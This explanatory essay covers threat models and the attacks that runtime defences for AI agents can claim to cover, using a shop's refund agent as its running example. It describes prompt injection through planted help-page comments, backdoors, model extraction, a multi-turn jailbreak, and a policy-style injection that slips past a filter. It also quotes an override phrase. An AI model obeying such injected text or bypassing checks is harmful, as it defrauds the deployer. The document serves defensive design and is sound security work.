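# Which attacks a runtime defence for AI systems can claim to cover

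## Threat models, trust boundaries and runtime defences

A runtime defence is a safeguard that blocks, alters or reports what goes into and comes out of a deployed AI system while it is in use. Companies put these defences around large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and around AI agents, in which a language model also calls other software to complete tasks. Attackers can reach such systems in several ways. They can write text that the model follows as an instruction (prompt injection), or plant data before release so that the trained model misbehaves (training poisoning). They can also copy a model's abilities by querying it (model extraction), take over the machines it runs on (infrastructure compromise), or exploit the messages, memory or authority of another AI agent (a cross-agent attack). A safeguard at one point in the system will hinder some of these attacks and do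 nothing about others, so anyone who sells, buys or relies on it needs to know which ones it covers.

In our example, a shop runs an AI agent to deal with its customers. The agent looks up the shop's help pages to answer questions and can issue refunds of up to 100 euros. An outside company, the model provider, hosts the language model. Text passes between the shop and the model through a gateway, which is software on the shop's side, and a filter in the gateway checks that text. A separate check guards the refund tool, the program that pays the money back. We call this whole system the refund agent and want to know whether it is secure.

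### What a threat model contains

Which attacks a runtime defence can claim to cover has no answer until the attacker is specified. In the textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* (2021), van Oorschot points out that two friends asked to explain the sentence "this computer is secure" would probably write different things. One of his examples is a hotel-room safe. The guest chooses the combination, and three wrong guesses lock the safe until hotel maintenance resets it. A thief who can only guess will very probably fail, but a thief on the maintenance staff can keep resetting the lock and guessing again. Whether the money is secure therefore depends on which thief the guest had in mind.

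A threat model puts this in writing. It states what is to be protected, against whom, with what abilities, and on what assumptions.

Assets are the things to protect. For the shop, they include the money in the refund account, the customers' order records and the continued operation of the service. The model provider would list the model itself first. So one system can have two threat models, and the shop's depends on the provider's. *Publish your TM* argues for making threat models public, in part because a firm that assembles a system from other people's parts can understand the whole from the threat models of the parts.

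An attacker has a goal (free money, say, or another customer's address), some access and some knowledge. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists seven kinds of attacker, mostly by access. They range from a user who can only send messages and read the replies to an insider with privileged access to the logs and settings. In between is an attacker who controls web pages or emails that the model may later read. One person can fit several of these kinds. In the survey's example, an attacker starts as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits for the system to retrieve it, and uses what the agent then does to gain further access. Attackers also differ in knowledge; an ordinary user may know which family of models the shop uses but not its hidden instructions or which filter it has bought.

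The last part of the threat model is its trust assumptions, the things it takes for granted. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, describe the best-known example, the usual assumptions for Internet protocols. The computers at either end are assumed to be sound, and the attacker is assumed to have almost complete control of the network between them, with the ability to read, delete or change any packet and forge new ones. They leave out compromised end computers because protecting against them is extraordinarily difficult, though they add that a good protocol can still limit the damage. A shop might similarly treat every customer message as possibly hostile while assuming that the provider's servers are trustworthy. That second assumption may be wrong, and writing it down lets somebody challenge it.

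Rescorla and Korver say a threat model should identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out of scope. A defence's scope is the set of attacks it is said to address, and all other attacks fall outside it, even if nobody has acknowledged this. No security system resists every attack, so some have to be excluded. Rescorla (2001) writes in *SSL and TLS* that a security model's job is to help designers decide which attacks are worth preventing. He also warns that if an attack that looked impractical turns out to be simple, systems stay exposed until people revise their models and defences.

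### The life of a language-model system

An attacker's access depends a good deal on when in the system's life the attack begins. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the life of a language-model system into eight stages and treat them as both security boundaries and steps in time. Published frameworks divide the field differently, but five broader stages are enough to follow the refund agent from beginning to end.

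*Data collection* comes first. The model provider gathers web pages, code, books, forum posts and examples people wrote to show a model how to follow instructions. The provider chooses the sources but does not write most of the text, and there is too much for anyone to check all of it by hand.

In *training*, the provider adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Pretraining does this on the large collection. Post-training then uses smaller sets of examples and preferences to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The deployer, the firm that builds a product on the model (here, the shop), may fine-tune the model by training it further on the deployer's own examples. The provider and deployer then share control of this stage. Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour, according to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, because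 it rewards finishing the task.

*Packaging and distribution* turns the result into files or a service. A firm that downloads a model receives the weights, a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), the code that runs the model, and perhaps an adapter. An adapter is a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour without changing the base weights. Some model repositories include code that executes as soon as the model loads. The refund agent avoids part of this exposure because the provider keeps the weights and sells access over the network, but both the shop and the provider still install software libraries from outside suppliers.

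At *deployment*, the shop makes most decisions. It chooses where its own software runs, which tools the model may call and with what permissions, and who holds the administrator passwords. If it rents servers, a cloud company controls the underlying machines.

The next stage is *use*, when control is weakest. The user of a plain chatbot decides everything the model receives. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, singles this out as the security characteristic of chatbots. An agent also takes in text from retrieved pages and from its tools, and the user may have written none of it.

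Moia and colleagues divide the whole sequence into development and operation. A runtime defence works during operation, after other people have collected the data, trained the model and shipped the software. The division is not perfectly clean, because firms retrain models on feedback from use, so a customer's rating of an answer can become training data.

An attack on the refund agent can enter at any stage. The first attack below is a backdoor, planted misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

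| Stage | Who controls it | One attack that enters there |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The model provider, using text by strangers | Somebody publishes pages that teach the model to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase |
| Training | The model provider and its contractors | A contractor slips corrupted examples into the data that teaches the model what to refuse |
| Packaging and distribution | The model provider and outside software suppliers | An intruder tampers with an update to a library that the gateway uses |
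| Deployment | The shop and its cloud company | A thief logs in with a stolen administrator password and raises the refund limit |
| Use | Customers, and anyone whose text the agent reads | A comment under a help page carries an instruction to pay out 100 euros |

### Trust boundaries and the trusted computing base

A trust boundary is a line in a system across which data and requests should not be trusted without a check. In van Oorschot's method, an analyst finds these boundaries by drawing a diagram of the system. The analyst includes every component and every link that carries data, marks the gateways where a control restricts or filters traffic, and draws a coloured box around each region with its own trust assumptions. The analyst then goes through the boxes and asks how each one's assumptions could fail.

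The refund agent has one boundary between the customer and the gateway, and another between the help pages and the prompt, the text that the gateway sends to the model. A third separates the shop from the provider, whose replies come from machines the shop does not run. The model's output crosses a fourth when it becomes a request to the refund tool. Software updates and administrator logins also cross into the shop's servers from outside, a route that is easy to leave off a drawing of the system because customers never use it.

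A trust boundary usually coincides with something concrete, such as a network connection or a login. The boundary around the help pages does not, because the pages end up in the same text as the shop's own instructions. The shop can put markers around the pages and tell the model to treat everything between them as information only. According to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, such markers help but don't provide the kind of separation that cryptography does, because the model handles instructions and data in the same natural language.

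This is one reason to put a firm boundary between the model and the resources it can access. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, recommends that designers treat the language model as a potential attacker and give it access to nothing they would withhold from one. Its author tied this February 2024 advice to the models of the time, but it does not depend on any one model's weaknesses because it is based only on what a successful attacker could do with the model's permissions.

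Every defence also depends on parts that must work correctly and stay uncorrupted, which together are called its trusted computing base. Suppose the shop claims that the agent can never pay a refund above 100 euros. That claim depends on the code that checks each refund, the stored limit, the server and operating system underneath, the people allowed to change the limit, and the refund tool accepting requests only from the checking code. It does not depend on the language model, because the check would reject a request for 101 euros even if an attacker dictated every word the model produced.

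Suppose the shop claims instead that the agent never follows instructions hidden in a help page. The filter then has to recognise such instructions, or the model has to ignore the ones the filter misses, even when the people who wrote them are trying to fool both. This is a much stronger assumption. Van Oorschot uses a bank to explain the difference between trusted and trustworthy. Customers trust a bank when they hand over their money, but if it goes bankrupt ten years later, it was not trustworthy. Similarly, a trusted computing base is a list of the parts a defence relies on, and showing that those parts are trustworthy takes separate evidence.

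### Three kinds of runtime defence

The filter in the shop's gateway is a *prompt-level filter*, a runtime defence that checks the text entering or leaving the model. It may compare the text with a list of known patterns or pass it to a second model for classification. It can block a message, remove part of it or raise an alarm. Its weakness is that attackers can change the script, formatting or language of a message while keeping its meaning. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call such defences probabilistic where they depend on a model to classify intent. NCC Group was more critical, counting watchdog models among the "soft" controls that can add a layer of defence but cannot serve as the main one.

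An *action gate* checks each tool call against a policy before it runs. For a refund, it receives a structured request containing the tool's name, an order number and an amount. It can look up facts that the model does not control, such as whether this customer placed the order and whether the shop has already refunded it. It can then allow the call, refuse it or pass it to a member of staff. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prefer this kind of fixed rule wherever a security property can be expressed outside the model. In their example, the model may propose a database query, but other software should decide whether the query runs.

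The gate has no information about the reason for a request. When two 80-euro refund requests reach it, one that a customer deserves and one caused by a planted comment, they can look identical. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. According to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, a full solution would have to record who authorised each action and which untrusted text had influenced it.

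Some attacks look harmless one request at a time. An *account monitor* looks for patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts, and it can slow an account down, suspend it or alert someone. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list query rate limits and the detection of unusual activity among the defences against an attacker who sends a great many queries, for instance to copy a model. A pattern takes time to form, so the first requests have normally gone through before the monitor detects anything. It also matters who runs the monitor, because the shop could watch its own customers, while the provider could watch all the firms that use its model.

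### Prevent, detect, contain, exclude

A defence can make four different claims about a class of attack. It can prevent the attack, detect it, contain it or exclude it.

Preventing an attack means stopping it. If an attacker gets the model to request a refund of 5,000 euros, the action gate refuses the request and no money moves. Prevention is the most demanding claim, because the defence must observe the attack, act in time, withstand attempts to disable or bypass it, and keep working once the attacker adapts.

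A defence that detects attacks without blocking them can claim only that someone will learn of them. For example, an account monitor might detect that thirty new accounts have each claimed a 99-euro refund in the same afternoon and alert the shop's staff. Much of the money may already be gone, but staff can still freeze the remaining claims and look for the cause.

Containing an attack means limiting the damage when it succeeds. Suppose the planted comment works and the agent pays out on a false claim. The gate has failed to stop the fraud, but its limit holds the loss to 100 euros per refund. Two hundred such refunds would still cost 20,000 euros, so a shop that wants to claim containment also needs a cap on the total. The same rule can support different claims about different attacks, since the 100-euro limit prevents a single enormous refund and contains a small fraudulent one.

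Excluding an attack means stating that the defence does not address it. The shop might state that neither its filter nor its gate is meant to find a backdoor in the provider's model. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) counts accepting a threat as a legitimate response to it. The guide is a draft from the security group of W3C, the web standards body, and W3C itself has not endorsed it. Accepting a threat shows readers that the designers knew about it and thought a solution was either unknown or unreasonable at that layer of the system. The guide uses the term "dependency threats" for threats that come from something a design relies on but does not control. For the shop, a backdoor in the provider's model is a dependency threat. The shop cannot retrain the model, but it can say that it depends on the model and ask what checks the provider has made.

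## How published frameworks and systems draw the boundary

A team listing the attacks its runtime defence does not cover will probably start from an existing list of attacks, and several public frameworks provide one. These frameworks name many of the same attacks but group them differently, which affects how easily a reader can tell which attacks a runtime defence could stop. Developers of runtime defences also publish their own scope statements, only some of which give reasons.

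### Four ways to sort the same attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the most systematic scheme. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. In the example of the comment under a help page that tells the refund agent to pay out 100 euros, the target is a generative system, as opposed to a predictive one such as an image classifier. The attacker strikes during use and wants to violate the system's integrity, which means making it do the wrong thing. The attacker only has to be able to write on a page the agent reads, and needs hardly any knowledge of the model.

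The index sorts attacks by type of system and then by the attacker's goal, so one attack can appear in several places. For generative AI, prompt injection appears under four goals: putting the system out of service, corrupting its behaviour, exposing private data and misusing the model. This suits an analyst who wants to know what could go wrong, but it is little help to a firm choosing a filter, which needs to know where it can stop the attack. The life-cycle stage is more useful for that, although it records when the attacker acts, not when the damage occurs. A backdoor planted during training may not cause harm, such as a false refund, until a year later.

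The AI Exchange, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), sorts attacks by both route and time. Its chapter *Runtime conventional security threats* distinguishes attacks that feed the model harmful input through normal use of the system from attacks during development, such as breaking into a training database. The chapter covers conventional attacks on the running system that have consequences specific to AI, such as a break-in that alters the documents the model retrieves. It leaves out ordinary attacks, such as stealing the user database, because many other guides cover them.

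This comes closest to what the shop needs, since a prompt-level filter sits directly in the path of harmful input. But an attack's route does not determine which defence it will meet. Either a customer posting a comment or an intruder editing the database could put a false instruction into the help pages. The Exchange treats these as different attacks, but the same text reaches the gateway either way, so a filter that checks retrieved pages is equally likely to catch it. OWASP advises treating stored content as untrusted input, whoever wrote it.

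The Exchange classifies rewriting a model's weights on a live server as a runtime attack. The controls it recommends are access control, checksums, encryption and hardware that isolates the model while it runs, none of which involves reading a prompt. A vendor can honestly sell "runtime protection" that does nothabout this attack, because "runtime" there describes when the product operates, not what it can inspect.

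OWASP also distinguishes a jailbreak, in which an agent drops its safety constraints but stays within its permitted tools and systems, from an agent escape, in which it goes beyond those tools and systems. In the chapter's example, a user gradually persuades a code-running agent, over eight turns, to try to list files it would have refused to touch at the start. The jailbreak works, but the escape fails because a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) blocks the command. OWASP adds that an agent with very broad permissions can do harm without escaping. The refund agent can do so even with narrow permissions, because a false refund of 90 euros is within its authority.

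OWASP's better-known list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, ranks risks by importance, regardless of stage. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition lists, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. OWASP (2026) says in its announcement that it checked the experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. The two did not always match, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running although the number of recorded incidents was fairly low. In a comment published with OWASP's announcement,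 Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says that judgement and the incident record match most clearly on excessive agency. That risk rose from sixth place to third, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company.

The Top 10 lists several kinds of problem. Prompt injection is an attack, whereas excessive agency is a condition the deployer creates by giving an agent more authority than it needs. Misinformation is a bad result that requires no attacker, and improper output handling is a fault in the software around the model. A filter might block some prompt injections, but it cannot cover excessive agency in the same sense, because the remedy is to remove permissions. A vendor that only claims to cover the Top 10 has therefore not explained what its product does about any one entry.

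ATLAS, a knowledge base from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, organises attacks by the attacker's steps. It lists tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each step, and under them techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. An attacker who steals a password, alters the help pages and collects refunds would use several techniques under several tactics. This structure helps defenders reconstruct an incident and find points where they could have stopped the attack. It does not provide a single category for "infrastructure compromise", because an attacker may use a compromised server at more than one step.

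ATLAS also changes quickly. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 15 tactics and 66 techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The security company Vectra AI lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, from November, and mentions a version 5.4.0 in February 2026 (*MITRE ATLAS explained*). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports further updates in April and a move to monthly releases. A product page that claims coverage of ATLAS without naming a version could be out of date within weeks.

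| Framework | Sorts by | Training poisoning | Model extraction | Infrastructure compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | System type, stage, goal, capability, knowledge | Mainly under availability and integrity violations; poisoned models also under supply-chain attacks | In the index, under predictive AI only, as a privacy compromise | No category of its own in the index |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Route and time | Development-time attacks; changing the weights of a live model is a conventional runtime attack | Attacks through input, if the attacker copies the model by using it | Conventional runtime attacks, where the consequences are specific to AI |
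| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | Importance of the risk | Fifth entry, data and model poisoning | No entry; the 2025 edition placed it under unbounded consumption | No entry; tampered components belong under supply chain risks |
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's steps | At whichever step it serves | One technique treats a copied model as preparation for a further attack | At whichever steps it serves |

### Two gaps in the lists

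NIST's contents pages list a section on model extraction in the half about predictive AI but no section of that name in the half about generative AI, and the index follows the same pattern. The generative entries do include extraction of prompts and training data, but those attacks are different from copying the model. A firm that used the generative index as its checklist might therefore exclude model extraction without noticing.

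Some companies do copy language models. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to collect training data from Claude.

The 2026 OWASP Top 10 has no separate entry for model theft. The 2025 edition covered it under *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, on the grounds that attackers who crash a service, run up its bill or clone its behaviour all rely on being able to send queries without proper limits. This is a reasonable account of the shared weakness, but it can mislead someone choosing a defence, because a customer who pays every invoice and stays below the rate limit may still be gradually copying the model.

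ATLAS suggests that model extraction can affect the shop even though the model belongs to the provider. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, keeps a copy of ATLAS in which one technique is to query a private model repeatedly and train a second model to imitate it. The attacker can then use the imitation to prepare harmful input. OWASP notes in the AI Exchange that an attacker who has stolen a model's weights can likewise experiment on a private copy without meeting any rate limit or detector. Someone could rehearse an attack on the refund agent this way and send only the version that worked. If the shop excludes model extraction, its claims about prompt injection should not depend on the account monitor seeing the attacker practise.

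### A boundary drawn by stage

Lee draws the boundary more directly than any of the four frameworks. Lee writes from the position of an imaginary company that runs a large language model as a service, and sets out the attacks and the available "defensive levers" at each stage. The table below is a condensed version of Lee's.

| Stage | Examples of attacks | Levers, according to Lee |
|---|---|---|
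| Training data | Poisoned documents, planted personal information | None, because the corpus is frozen |
| Training | Backdoors through fine-tuning, gaming of human feedback | None, because the weights are frozen |
| Deployment | Tampered software packages that steal credentials | Inventories of software components, signed images, reproducible builds |
| Serving infrastructure | Leaks between customers, stolen credentials | Separation of customers, regular key changes, rate limits at the gateway |
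| Request | Prompt injection, jailbreaks | Filters before and after the model |
| User session | Copying by repeated queries, denial of service, misuse of agents | Detection of unusual behaviour, a graduated series of interventions |

Lee groups the top two rows under the heading "baked-in: no runtime lever", the deployment and infrastructure rows under "structural runtime", and the last two under "live runtime". Lee uses "runtime" broadly. The deployment row includes signing a software image, which happens before the system serves any customers, so a firm that sells only a filter could not use this table to claim that it covers that row.

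The paper concentrates on the serving side because a model's weaknesses depend on its data, training and architecture, which the operator cannot change after release without expensive retraining. It adds that the operator can see all the traffic on the serving platform and use familiar tools there, such as rate limits and blocklists, which work with any model.

An operator cannot remove a backdoor while the model is running, because that takes retraining, but may still be able to limit what the backdoor does. The phrase "no runtime lever" is therefore too strong. The shop's action gate, for instance, would refuse a 5,000-euro refund whether a planted comment or a backdoor had led the model to request it. The entry "None" is correct for defences that claim to repair the model, but not for those that claim to contain it.

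Not everyone has the controls in the table. Lee writes as the provider, who owns the serving platform. The shop rents access to a model, so it cannot separate customers on the provider's machines or compare traffic across the provider's accounts. It does control the refund tool, which the provider may never see. For a deployer to use a stage table to divide up the work, the table needs a column showing who operates each control.

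One of Lee's exclusions is a good model because readers learn both what the detector does not cover and what kind of defence would be needed to cover it. The detector judges one user session at a time, and Lee leaves coordinated campaigns across several kinds of attack out of its scope. Lee explains that recognising a campaign requires combining data from many accounts, which a tool that scores single sessions does not do.

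### What actual defences leave out

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system built around an action gate. The software sits between a language model and the files, commands and outside services an agent can use, and it usually runs on the user's own machine.

Jin and colleagues' threat model for Agentao has most of what a reader would want. The assets are local files, passwords and other secrets, stored memory, connected services, the integrity of tool results, and the audit logs. Hostile text may come from a user, a web page, a tool, a plugin or another agent. The trusted computing base includes the host application and Agentao's own enforcement code, and the operating system is assumed to behave as documented. Jin and colleagues do not trust the model's plans. They treat the model as an unreliable component that others can manipulate, but not as malicious itself.

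Agentao's non-goals include a fully compromised host, kernel or operating-system account. The reason is clear from the trust assumptions, since an intruder who controls the host can rewrite the permission rules or switch the gate off. The non-goals also include training-time attacks, model extraction and general jailbreak resistance "as standalone problems". The only explanation given for these is that Agentao has a narrower goal, which is to reduce the model's authority and keep a record of what happened.

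The Agentao paper's own list of assets offers a better reason to exclude model copying. The list does not include the model, so copying it harms nothing that Agentao sets out to protect. Excluding training-time attacks is harder to justify. If a backdoored model proposes deleting a folder, the gate handles this like any other bad proposal from an unreliable model, and Agentao may well stop it. The phrase "as standalone problems" in the non-goals allows for this, but a reader who skims them could conclude that Agentao offers no help at all against a poisoned model.

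Which attacks Agentao stops depends on rules that somebody has to write. It first refuses any action on a fixed unsafe list and any change attempted in read-only mode. It then applies the restrictions for the current run, followed by the host's rules and those of the chosen permission mode. If no rule matches, it asks for confirmation where the tool's settings require it, and otherwise allows the call. If a shop connected its refund tool but forgot both the 100-euro rule and the confirmation setting, a valid request for 5,000 euros would go through. The attack is in scope because the paper's table of threats includes "over-privileged action", but nothing in this installation prevents it.

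llmshieldr, an R package that scans text going to and from a language model, has modest aims. Its *Threat Model* describes it as an application-level guardrail and "not a complete security boundary". Its exclusions include protection against compromised model providers, dependencies or infrastructure, as well as alignment during training, network firewalls, authorisation of tool calls, rate limiting across several machines and full multilingual coverage. The document gives no reasons for these exclusions. Some are easy to infer, since a package that runs inside an application cannot inspect the model provider's servers. But a reader cannot tell whether full multilingual coverage is missing because it is infeasible or because nobody has written it yet, and the answer would matter to a business with customers in several countries.

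The document is more informative about attacks that the package only partly covers. For poisoned retrieval documents, for example, it says that lists of approved sources and simple anomaly checks help, but that llmshieldr cannot score where a document came from and has no map of which documents to trust. For disguised prompt injections, it lists the existing checks and says they still need a larger set of adversarial tests. A developer can then add the missing control or run the missing tests.

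The items in scope are worded carefully. They include "direct and indirect prompt-injection language", which covers phrases that look like injections and is a much weaker claim than stopping prompt injection. According to the document, users also should not describe the package as providing complete OWASP coverage. There is no mention of model extraction, but the package has token and request budgets that might slow someone trying to copy a model, so readers can't tell whether extraction is partly covered or was forgotten.

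Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, makes much larger claims and gives fuller reasons. The paper compares OpenClaw, a popular program for running a personal AI agent, with enclawed-oss, a hardened version that Metere developed. The central check in enclawed-oss compares what the agent changed with what the audit log records. D is the collection of actual changes, and S is the collection of successful actions in the log, with each item in both specifying the kind of action and its target. The check passes only if D = S.

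For the refund agent, a payment with no log entry would be a bypass of the gate, and a log entry with no payment would be a forgery. If the gate approved a refund to one customer but the money went to another, D and S would each contain an item missing from the other. Metere also considers an approved action that fails halfway. The log marks it as failed and S omits it, so any partial change appears only in D.

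The attacker in Metere's threat model can read all the source code and control any text the program processes, but cannot compromise the host process, the keys that establish trust, the storage that holds the log, or the cryptography. The check needs these limits because somebody who could rewrite both the log and the program that reads it could make D equal S after any theft. Metere recommends other controls for the excluded cases, including process isolation, independently validated cryptography, storage that nobody can overwrite and, for collusion by an operator, dividing duties between people. A buyer can turn these exclusions into a checklist.

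Theft that only reads data is excluded for a different reason. Copying a customer's address changes nothing, so D and S still match and comparing them reveals no theft. Few reasons for an exclusion are better, because this one follows from the mechanism and anyone can verify it.

The boundary is less clear for prompt injection. Metere calls the defences of enclawed-oss complete on two surfaces, including content, which covers prompt injection. In the same passage, the paper puts indirect injection through "ungated tool-output channels" out of scope and leaves it to future work. Yet its threat model assumes the attacker controls what tools return. A shop whose agent reads help pages through a tool would need to know whether that channel is gated to tell which statement applies.

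The way a developer scores a test can also exclude attacks. Metere reports perfect recall for enclawed-oss, meaning that it caught every attack that counted, against zero for OpenClaw. Metere acknowledges that the detection patterns had been tuned to the templates used to build 1,600 of the test messages. Ten language models wrote other attack messages for the test, but Metere counted a message as an attack only if the gate blocked it or a fixed set of patterns recognised it, so a message that got past both did not count as a miss.

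Metere then added five patterns for strings that look like secret keys and corrected an existing one. In a rerun with four of the models, the gate caught 14.6% more messages in the relevant category, with no new false alarms. Recall was 1.000 before and after the change, even though the gate had previously let those extra messages through.

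## What a defence must do before it can claim an attack

Perfect recall on a set of test messages, such as Metere reported for enclawed-oss, is weak evidence that a defence covers an attack, because real attackers write their own messages. A buyer learns more by asking whether the defence can observe the attack and intervene in time, whether the attacker can disable or bypass it, and whether it still works once the attacker adapts.

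These four coverage conditions combine requirements that computer scientists drew up for shared computers in the 1970s, later results on what a monitor can enforce, and the usual assumption in cryptography that the attacker knows how the system works. They are not an established standard. Prompt injection and jailbreaks are the most favourable tests for a runtime defence, because the hostile text has to pass through the channel that the defence already checks.

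### The four coverage conditions

A defence can *observe* an attack if it receives the information that distinguishes the attack from ordinary use. The filter in the shop's gateway receives the text of every help page, including any comment a stranger planted there. But a thief who raises the refund limit with a stolen administrator password sends nothing through the gateway, so the filter cannot observe that attack.

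*Intervening in time* means acting before the harm occurs. The refund agent's action gate runs before each payment. A program that reads the payment log at midnight gets much the same information, but by then the money may have been gone for twelve hours.

An attacker *disables* a defence by altering it or switching it off, and *bypasses* it by using a route it does not check. Suppose the agent can also run commands on the shop's server, where a file holds the password for the payment company. An attacker could get the agent to use that password to pay a refund without the refund tool, and the gate would never run. A defence also fails this condition if the attacker controls the machine it runs on.

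Under the *adaptation* condition, the attacker knows how the defence works and can try again. If a filter blocks any comment that contains "ignore your previous instructions", the attacker will reword the instruction to read like part of a returns policy.

A defence must meet all four conditions to claim that it prevents an attack. To claim detection, it does not need to intervene in time, provided that somebody acts on the alert. To claim containment, it must meet the conditions for the damage rather than for the attack. For example, the gate can limit a refund without any information about the planted comment that led to it, as long as every refund goes through the gate.

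### Anderson's reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The danger was that a user with a legitimate account could write a program to seize control of the machine, and locks and guards would not stop someone who was allowed to log in. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

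Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, and the system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody could know whether it met the first two requirements.

The study applied these demands to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. However, programs needed the operating system for jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke the check. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either. It contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since testers had broken into it several times.

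The refund agent's gate can meet all three demands. It compares an amount with a limit and looks up an order, and the code is short enough for a programmer to check every path through it. A filter built on a second language model cannot meet the demand for complete testing, because nobody can try it on every paragraph a stranger might write.

Even a perfect reference monitor relies on other safeguards. Anderson assumed that the system had correctly identified its users, that the equipment and communication lines were physically protected, and that the hardware worked. The gate has the same limits. If a thief logs in with a customer's stolen password and claims a refund on that customer's order, the gate will allow the refund.

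### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a correctly built monitor can enforce. His monitor watches the steps a system takes during one run and halts the system if the next step would break the policy. It has no information about later steps or other possible runs.

Three restrictions follow. The monitor has to evaluate each run on its own. If it rejects the beginning of a run, it rejects every continuation, so the policy cannot be one that a later step could still satisfy. And if a run breaks the policy, the monitor must be able to detect the violation after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets these restrictions is a *safety property*, which means that every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. The term comes from the study of computer programs and is much narrower than "AI safety".

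"No refund above 100 euros" is a safety property, because once the agent has paid 101 euros, nothing later in the run can change that. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this rule by storing only whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the first read, then halts the program at the first attempt to send.

The rule "every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because no finite beginning of a run can break it. However long a customer has waited, the refund could still arrive later. A monitor that can only halt the agent would not help, because halting it does not issue the refund. A monitor that can add its own steps, such as issuing the overdue refund, can enforce some policies that a halting monitor cannot.

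Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce at most safety properties, and there are some safety properties they cannot enforce. For example, "nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property because a wait of 61 seconds breaks it, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program.

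The rule also has to cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule against sending has to include them all. This is easy for a refund tool with one entry point but much harder for an agent that can run arbitrary commands, because the agent might send data by email, by loading a web address or by writing to a shared folder. Jin and colleagues therefore claim no formal proof of safety for Agentao, and say that it still needs secure tools, careful policies and defences in the model itself.

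### Policies that compare runs

Some policies concern a whole set of runs, so a monitor cannot check them by looking at one run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of requiring the average response time over all runs to be under one second. Whether one slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the others are, whereas a limit on the average within each run is a condition on single runs. The paper calls a policy on sets of runs a hyperproperty and formally defines it as a set of sets of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the complete set of the system's runs is one of the hyperproperty's members.

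The main examples concern secrets. A policy called noninterference requires that what users with low clearances observe would stay the same if everything users with high clearances did were removed. Checking this means comparing a run that includes the secret activity with one that doesn't.

The ideal rule against prompt injection has much the same form. A shop might want a rule that strangers' comments never affect which refunds the agent pays. Whether a 90-euro refund broke that rule depends on what the agent would have done without the comment. The gate can check only the actual run, so it cannot enforce the rule exactly.

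A defence can enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, for instance that after the agent has read a page open to public comments, a member of staff must approve any refund. A comment can then no longer cause an automatic refund, but the rule also delays many deserved ones. Schneider notes this drawback of substituting a stronger policy. In the extreme case, the policy permits no runs at all, which prevents attacks but also prevents legitimate sales.

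Blocking can also break a hyperproperty that the system satisfied before. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If the program is then restricted to always output the secret bit, it reveals the secret, even though it does only what was allowed before. A shop's filter could cause a similar leak if it blocks a reply only when the reply contains a customer's real address. An attacker could have the agent repeat one guessed address after another and see which reply the filter blocks.

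### A planted comment meets the filter and the gate

Suppose an attacker with a real 90-euro order posts a comment under the shop's help page on broken lamps, claiming that the new returns policy requires the agent to log every question about a broken lamp by refunding the customer's latest order. The attacker then asks the agent about a broken lamp.

The gateway retrieves the page, and the filter checks it before the model receives it. The comment contains no threats, odd symbols or requests to ignore earlier instructions. It looks like routine policy text, which is common on help pages. The filter has no record of the shop's real policy to compare it with, so it lets the page through. The model reads the page and requests a refund of 90 euros. The gate confirms that the order belongs to this customer, that the shop has not already refunded it and that the amount is below 100 euros. The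 shop then pays.

A comment demanding 5,000 euros might have got past the filter just as easily, but the gate would have refused the payment.

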